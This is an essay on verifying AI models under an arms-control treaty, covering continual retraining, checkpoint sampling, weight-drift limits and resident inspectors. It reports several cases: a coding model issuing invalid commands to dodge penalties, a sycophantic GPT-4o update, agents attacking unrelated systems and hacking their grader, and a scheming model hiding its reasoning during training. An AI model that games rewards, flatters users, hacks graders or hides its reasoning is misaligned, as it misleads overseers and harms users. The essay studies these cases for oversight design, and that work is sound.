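The clearest documented case of continual updating is Cursor, a coding tool whose developer now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI trained its Grok 4.5 model alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so a developer of large general models can now draw on experience of running such a system.

Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains it on users' reactions. In their simplified version, a suggestion earns 0.75 if accepted and −0.25 if rejected, while showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted therefore has an expected reward of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model learns to make suggestions only when p is at least 25 per cent. The new model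 made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

The method works only with reactions to the current version of the model, so the company has to deploy each new checkpoint before it can collect data for the next training step. The whole cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours. In each cycle, Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs a set of automated tests, and deploys the new checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse.

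At these speeds, a rule that applied to every checkpoint would produce a long queue.

| Time between checkpoints | Waiting under a 10-day rule | Waiting under a 90-day rule | New checkpoints a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours (Composer) | 48 | 432 | 1,752 |
| 2 hours (Tab, slower) | 120 | 1,080 | 4,380 |
| 1.5 hours (Tab, faster) | 160 | 1,440 | 5,840 |

The queue would form only if the developer kept training without deploying the results, but Cursor's method depends on deploying them. Under a strict 10-day wait, Cursor could train Composer for one step, wait, deploy the result, and collect reactions before the next step. That would allow about 36 steps a year instead of 1,752. The developer could instead keep training on reactions to the old version, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.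 The safety wait could therefore encourage a less reliable training method.

annawang's rule might not reach Cursor at all. It restricts internal use, whereas these checkpoints go straight to customers, and the minimum capability level would probably exempt Tab. A treaty would need to cover deployment to customers too, or a state could train a strong model on the public in the same way.

The queue could also grow if developers make separate versions for different customers, as Cursor is exploring with Composer. If 100 customers each had their own version, updated every five hours, the developer would file 175,200 hashes a year. However, Jackson and colleagues expect models to work on longer tasks and get feedback less often, which could make updates less frequent.

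### Small gains and odd habits

The measured improvements to Composer 1.5 were too small to set off any capability trigger. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13 per cent, and responses came 10.3 per cent faster.

But Composer also learned two habits its developers had not intended. The company originally discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without a change, its rate of editing would have fallen steeply. The developers noticed through monitoring and changed the rewards.

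Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tasks, because people trying to finish their work will complain. The argument is persuasive when a coding tool stops editing code, but much less so when users like the bad behaviour.

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was a case of that kind. By then the company had made five major updates to the model under the same name since May 2024, each with new post-training. The April version combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to the company's early assessment in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

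The update passed the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

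An identity trigger would have flagged the update because the weights had changed. But a 10-day wait might not have exposed the flattery, since running the same tests for longer would have produced the same good scores. The delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to follow up the experts' unease. Sunday's repair changed the model's behaviour without changing its hash, so a register would need to include the standing instructions as well as the weights.

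Registration helps when a state rolls back to earlier weights. If those weights have already completed their wait, the hash proves it, and the state needs no new wait or emergency exception. A treaty should make such rollbacks as easy as possible.

OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it prominently. Other companies also change models without telling users. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. All but three affected models with published weights, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, would not give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Some of the 37 may reflect new software or hardware rather than new weights, but an inspecting state that relied on public announcements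 would have missed them either way.

### Sampling and grouping

Nobody could fully inspect every checkpoint of a continually updated model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the EU code, under which at least 20 business days are appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, and notes that METR's active work on GPT-5 took three weeks. Composer could have 134 new checkpoints in 20 business days. Spending three weeks on each of the 1,752 checkpoints in a year would keep about 100 teams busy all year. A 10-day wait is shorter than either period, even if only one checkpoint needs inspection.

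Inspectors could run quick automated tests on every checkpoint and examine only a random sample closely. They should choose the sample after the hashes are on file so that the state can't prepare it, which requires the state to keep every checkpoint. The storage would be manageable. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving a checkpoint every five hours for a year would take about 350 terabytes, or 15 large hard drives.

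Sampling works better the longer a problem lasts. If inspectors examine 5 of the 48 checkpoints from a 10-day period and a dangerous trait appears in only one, they have a 10 per cent chance of picking it. If the trait persists for two and a half days, it appears in 12 checkpoints, and the chance of picking at least one rises to 78 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at finding behaviours like Composer's, which build up over many updates, but is likely to miss a checkpoint that a state deliberately uses for five hours and then replaces. Inspectors would have to examine 44 of the 48 checkpoints to have a 90 per cent chance of catching it.

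Inspectors would also need to know which checkpoint did which work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies keep a database of everything their chips do. Each entry for customer requests, internal use or monitoring would name the model. An auditor could use these entries to detect a checkpoint being used before its waiting period ended, if they included hashes and not just names such as "m6-preview". Entries for research jobs would list the code and data but not the model, so a company could hide its use of an unfinished checkpoint in a research job unless a treaty required those entries to name the model too.

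Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, audits could keep the error in a company's reported computing to about 6 per cent. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that is 600 chips, and a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 can run on 16. These audits could serve their purpose of showing roughly how much computing went into research, but they could not rule out that the company had run a checkpoint before it was allowed to.

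The treaty could also shorten the queue by treating each week's checkpoints as a single version. A 10-day wait would then leave one or two weekly groups pending, and a 90-day wait about 13. If one checkpoint failed, its whole group would fail, much as under START I's mobile-launcher rule. Inspectors would normally test the last checkpoint, since it contains the week's accumulated changes, plus a few earlier ones at random in case the state had repaired the model just before the deadline.

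If every checkpoint must wait before deployment, registering checkpoints in groups does not help a developer that needs to deploy each one to train the next. The treaty would have to let the developer use the checkpoints in a group immediately, before inspectors see them. It would then need to limit how much the model could change in the meantime.

### Limits on total drift

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers a useful way to think about such a limit. It writes the new weights as θ₁ = θ₀ + εh, where θ₀ is the old weights, h is the direction of the change and ε is its size. For a treaty, θ₀ should be the last inspected weights, for the same reason as with a capability baseline. A program in a data centre that both states trusted could compute ε and reveal only that number, so the weights would stay secret.

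Suppose that each update moves the weights by 0.01 per cent of their total length, and the treaty requires a new inspection at 0.5 per cent. If all the updates point the same way, the model reaches the limit after 50 updates, or about 10 days. If their directions are unrelated, much of the movement cancels out and the distance grows only with the square root of the number of updates, so the model takes 2,500 updates, or 17 months, to reach the limit. That is too long between inspections, so the treaty would also need to set a maximum interval.

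How far the weights move is also an unreliable measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. Rounding weights to 256 levels can move them by about 0.9 per cent of their length (assuming they follow a bell curve and the levels span four standard deviations on each side). This would exceed the limit but hardly change the model's answers. A small fine-tune that made a model broadly misaligned might stay well within the limit.

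The effect of a small weight change on a model's outputs depends on the change's direction h as well as its size ε. The average difference between the old and new models' output probabilities, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is roughly ½ε²·hᵀFh, where F is a matrix that records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. Doubling ε makes the difference about four times as large, but changing h can alter it by a much greater factor. A limit on distance restricts ε but not h.

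Inspectors could measure the difference in outputs directly by giving both models the same prompts and comparing the probabilities that each assigns to the next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports a token cost of 14 cents a year for its single-token method, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives, so inspectors could afford to check every checkpoint. A model whose weights had only been rounded would pass easily. But the result depends on the prompts, which would have to stay secret, and the test would miss a trait that appears only in response to a particular cue unless the prompts happened to include that cue.

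The two limits fail in different cases, so a treaty could use both and require an inspection when a model exceeded either. Before the treaty takes effect, the parties would have to set the levels by experiment, for example by measuring how far known harmless updates and known harmful fine-tunes move a model. Updates that kept a model within both limits could then go into use as soon as the state had filed their hashes, and inspectors would test a sample later.

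If a sampled checkpoint failed, the state would have to return to the last inspected version. OpenAI managed a similar rollback in about a day, so a 48-hour deadline would be reasonable. The rollback would not undo what the faulty version had already done, including any training data it had generated for other models.

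## Resident inspectors and pre-approved change plans

A treaty would depend less on how it defines a new model if inspectors stayed on site permanently, if states approved future changes in advance, or if every new use of a model required a review. Governments and companies have tried all three approaches, though never in a treaty on AI.

### The inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also let each country station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. In July 1988, 24 American inspectors arrived at Votkinsk, a closed city in the Urals. That same month, 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the banned Pershing II. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring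 Inspections* explains that the inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but could not enter the plant.

The Votkinsk plant still legally assembled the SS-25, the missile at the centre of the SALT II dispute. The Americans had to make sure that no SS-20, which was banned, left the plant in an SS-25 canister. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar rail cars, but the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres. Inspectors could weigh, measure and scan any rail car large enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister and look inside. If the plant had shipped 80 missiles in a year and ten had been disguised SS-20s, eight random checks would have had a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one.

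At Magna, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, Soviet inspectors started with a tape measure and a measuring rod to check whether any cargo was longer than 3.68 metres and wider than 1.02, the size of a Pershing II first stage. In December 1989 the two governments reduced the length to 3.25 metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The INF Treaty banned whole classes of missile, so inspectors never had to judge whether a permitted missile had changed too much. They still needed an agreed size for checking cargo, which the governments had to revise after 18 months.

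The right to keep inspectors at the two plants lasted 13 years. Both countries would have lost it sooner if, after the second year, the Soviet Union had gone 12 months without assembling a missile that resembled a banned one. Monitoring ended at both on 31 May 2001, according to DTRA, a US defence agency.

An AI treaty could station inspectors at the network links through which weights leave a training data centre. For a 200-gigabyte model, the state might have to declare every transfer above 50 gigabytes. Inspectors would then not need a definition of a generation, but they would see only changes that involved a transfer above that limit. An adapter of the kind described earlier would take up only about 320 megabytes and could pass unnoticed. Inspectors would also miss a model that its developer trained and used in the same building.

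### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to give outsiders more access than INF inspectors ever had. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. The paper cites as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

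Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun this work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members use company equipment in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

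OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
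|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

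Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a critic who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Its terms are more generous than a year earlier, when the contracts excerpted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required assessors to get written approval before they published anything.

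Redactions can remove much of a report's value even if the company has no veto. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this, so readers knew how much they were taking on trust, but a rival government would hardly accept conclusions on those terms. A treaty could require that a joint commission of the two states receive the complete findings, as in the Transluce pilot, where they go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

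OpenAI's rule on conversations would be more harmful in a treaty. Under this rule, Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If the same rule applied to treaty inspectors and an engineer told one of them about an undeclared model, the declaring state could suppress the report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo Research is free to disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but a treaty should go further and let a refusal trigger an inspection.

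### Problems that disappear during training

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) that outsiders need access during training because the final checkpoint can appear safe even when earlier ones did not. The paper is mainly concerned with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model escapes detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to predict its behavior in other situations. Both may become more likely as training proceeds, so testers who see an intermediate checkpoint might catch a tendency while the model still expresses it openly.

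The developer's fixes can also hide a problem. Suppose its staff notice alarming reasoning in ten checkpoints and each time train the model on examples of better reasoning. The final model may be safe, or it may have learned to hide such reasoning, and the final checkpoint looks the same in both cases. Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to review a log of what developers saw and how they responded. A resident inspector with this log would also notice a fix made just before a scheduled test, which a visiting inspector would miss.

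Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The article also notes that models may recognise tests, and that risk depends on a company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model.

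The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that harm can begin before release. The argument about scheming is more speculative. Apollo Research is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and acknowledges that nobody has yet seen it emerge in a real training run. Apollo also plans to sell or provide such assessments, so it has an interest in their being seen as necessary.

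Resident inspectors could follow the whole training run, so they would not have to decide when one model ends and the next begins. But they could not read everything. For a first trial, Apollo Research suggests looking at the data used to train the model between two nearby checkpoints that behave "markedly" differently. The treaty would still have to define how much change counts as marked, so that inspectors know which data to examine.

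### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI get future changes authorized in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan include the changes the maker intends, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device. The maker can then make the listed changes without a new application for each one.

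Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains that, without a pre-approved change plan, every significant change needs a separate authorisation. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) thought these plans would be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve.

Suppose a company sells a program that finds tumours in chest scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the program still finds at least 92 per cent of the tumours in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. Retraining the program to diagnose heart disease would change its intended use and require a new review. Any other significant change outside the plan would also require one, so the FDA still relies on the word "significant", but only for changes that nobody foresaw.

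A short treaty version might read:

1. At each inspection, the declaring state may submit a plan listing the changes it intends to make to the model in the next six months, including new training, tools and permissions.
2. The plan names tests of ability and disposition for each change. The inspecting state may add tests and keep their content secret.
3. A changed model may score at most 3 points above the inspected model in any dangerous field, and at most 2 points worse on any test of disposition.
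4. Before using a changed model, the declaring state files its hash and test results and stores a copy for inspectors.
5. A change outside the plan, a score beyond these limits or an amendment to the plan requires a new inspection before use.

Under this text, a developer could update a model every few hours without waiting for inspectors, as long as it ran the tests each time. The pre-approved changes could include rewording the model's instructions to make it more polite, but giving the model permission to alter its own training code would presumably require an inspection first.

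The plan's list and limits now define significant change, and the two states would negotiate them for one model at a time. This should be easier than finding one definition that fits all models. But a plan can only set limits on problems that somebody has thought to test for. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have passed unless the plan had included a test for flattery.

States could also abuse the process. The declaring state might list a change as vague as "improvements to programming", which could cover almost any training. The inspecting state might reject every plan to slow its rival down. When the FDA rejects a plan, the applicant can do little except revise it or apply for each change separately, but neither state in a treaty has the FDA's authority over the other. If the states could not agree on a plan, the treaty's ordinary triggers should apply. The declaring state would then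 have a reason to propose a precise plan, since a rejection would bring more inspections. The inspecting state would also have some reason to accept a good plan, because rejecting it would give its own staff more models to examine.

Medical devices are also much easier to plan for. A program that reads scans has one purpose, and doctors can check its answers against later diagnoses. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, so a plan that covered all of them would be very long. A plan that covered only a few would leave most changes to the ordinary rules.

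### Reviews when a model's use changes

A treaty could also require a review when a model gets a new role, even if its weights have not changed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes this kind of check, requiring one review before a model moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and another before release.

The reviews draw on safety cases. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument, built from specific, testable claims, that the company adequately manages the risks of an activity. It must state its assumptions and the remaining risk. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine safety cases for training, evaluation, internal use and release, and to check whether its teams kept to the conditions.

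Inspectors can see a change of use in the declaring state's records. Granting 5,000 employees access to a model creates accounts, permissions and usage logs, which inspectors can check without measuring how much more capable the model is. The rule would also apply to an old model that a state connects to a power grid or military network for the first time.

A developer could get around the rule by defining "research" too broadly. If 50 researchers may test a model without a review, the developer could classify 500 programmers as researchers and have them use it for their daily work. The treaty would need to limit how many people and automated agents could use a model before its review, and which tasks they could give it. It would also need a stage for training and evaluation, since a review before staff use would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident.

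It is harder to decide which updates need another review after the first. Suppose a model passes its review for staff use in January and the developer retrains it every week. By June the model is very different, but its use has not changed. Reviewing every update would amount to an identity trigger, while reviewing only the important ones would require a definition of "important". UK AISI suggests some changes that could prompt retesting after release: new tools, fine-tuning for a specific field, longer inputs, or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. But its list begins with "significant system changes", so it also relies on a judgment about which changes are important.

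### Rivals as residents

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI come from organisations the companies chose. Under a treaty between the United States and China, the inspectors might work for the other country's government. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined data from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an institution, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 4.9 per cent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time.

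Inspectors from a rival state could learn valuable secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that fit in a few sentences, such as an idea for a better algorithm. Limits on copying protect the first kind. Ten trillion text fragments at four bytes each take up 40 terabytes, so an inspector limited to copying 1 gigabyte a day would need about 110 years to remove them. But an inspector can memorise an algorithm. Companies protect such secrets with confidentiality agreements, which no court could enforce against a rival government.

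The inspectors could instead send questions to the developer, which would apply them to its training data and return only scores or a few examples. This protects the developer but shows it what the inspectors are looking for. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, including test questions that lose their value once developers have seen them. The treaty would need either a data centre that both states trusted or inspectors who stayed outside the laboratory, as they did at Votkinsk, and learned less as a result.

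An international institution might ease the fear of espionage, but it would have trouble finding staff. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation (OPCW) at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Stationing thirty inspectors at each of ten laboratories would take 300 people, about three times the OPCW's inspectorate. At $1 million each, they would cost $300 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of building frontier AI but large for an arms-control body. Not all of them would need to be top engineers, though. The American team at Votkinsk included 23 employees of a contractor, among them translators, technicians and cooks.

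Inspectors would also depend on their hosts. Soviet engineers prepared the site for the monitoring equipment at Votkinsk and built the Americans' housing. A year after the treaty took effect, the imaging system for scanning rail cars still did not work, so the US government did not consider the monitoring fully operational. A year's delay would be much more serious for AI, because Andersson Sundén and colleagues think its capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Transluce likewise depends on OpenAI, which supplies its devices and decides on its requests for more access. But Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and treaty inspectors should have the same right. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluators may achieve little if they lack access and resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

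Remote monitoring could replace some resident inspectors. In the Alva Myrdal Centre's data, institutional inspectors used it eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring of indicators such as electricity use and chip exports, with visits when something looks wrong. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, because states have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

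The data support this only weakly. With 99 mechanisms, 4.9 per cent can be at most four cases, so the contrast between bilateral and multilateral treaties rests partly on a few agreements. The frequency of remote monitoring also does not show how well it worked. Electricity data might reveal a large new training run but not a fine-tune costing a few cents, and somebody would still have to set a threshold for unusual activity.

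The most serious problem for resident inspection is that a state can improve a copy of its model at a hidden site, which also defeats compute triggers. The American inspectors at Votkinsk could not have seen an SS-20 assembled in another city, and a copy of a model's weights is far easier to move than a missile factory. Resident inspectors might notice that senior engineers had left or that chips stood idle, but this would be weak evidence at best. If the improved model came back to the declared laboratory, the treaty could treat it as new, however small the change, until the state had accounted for its training.
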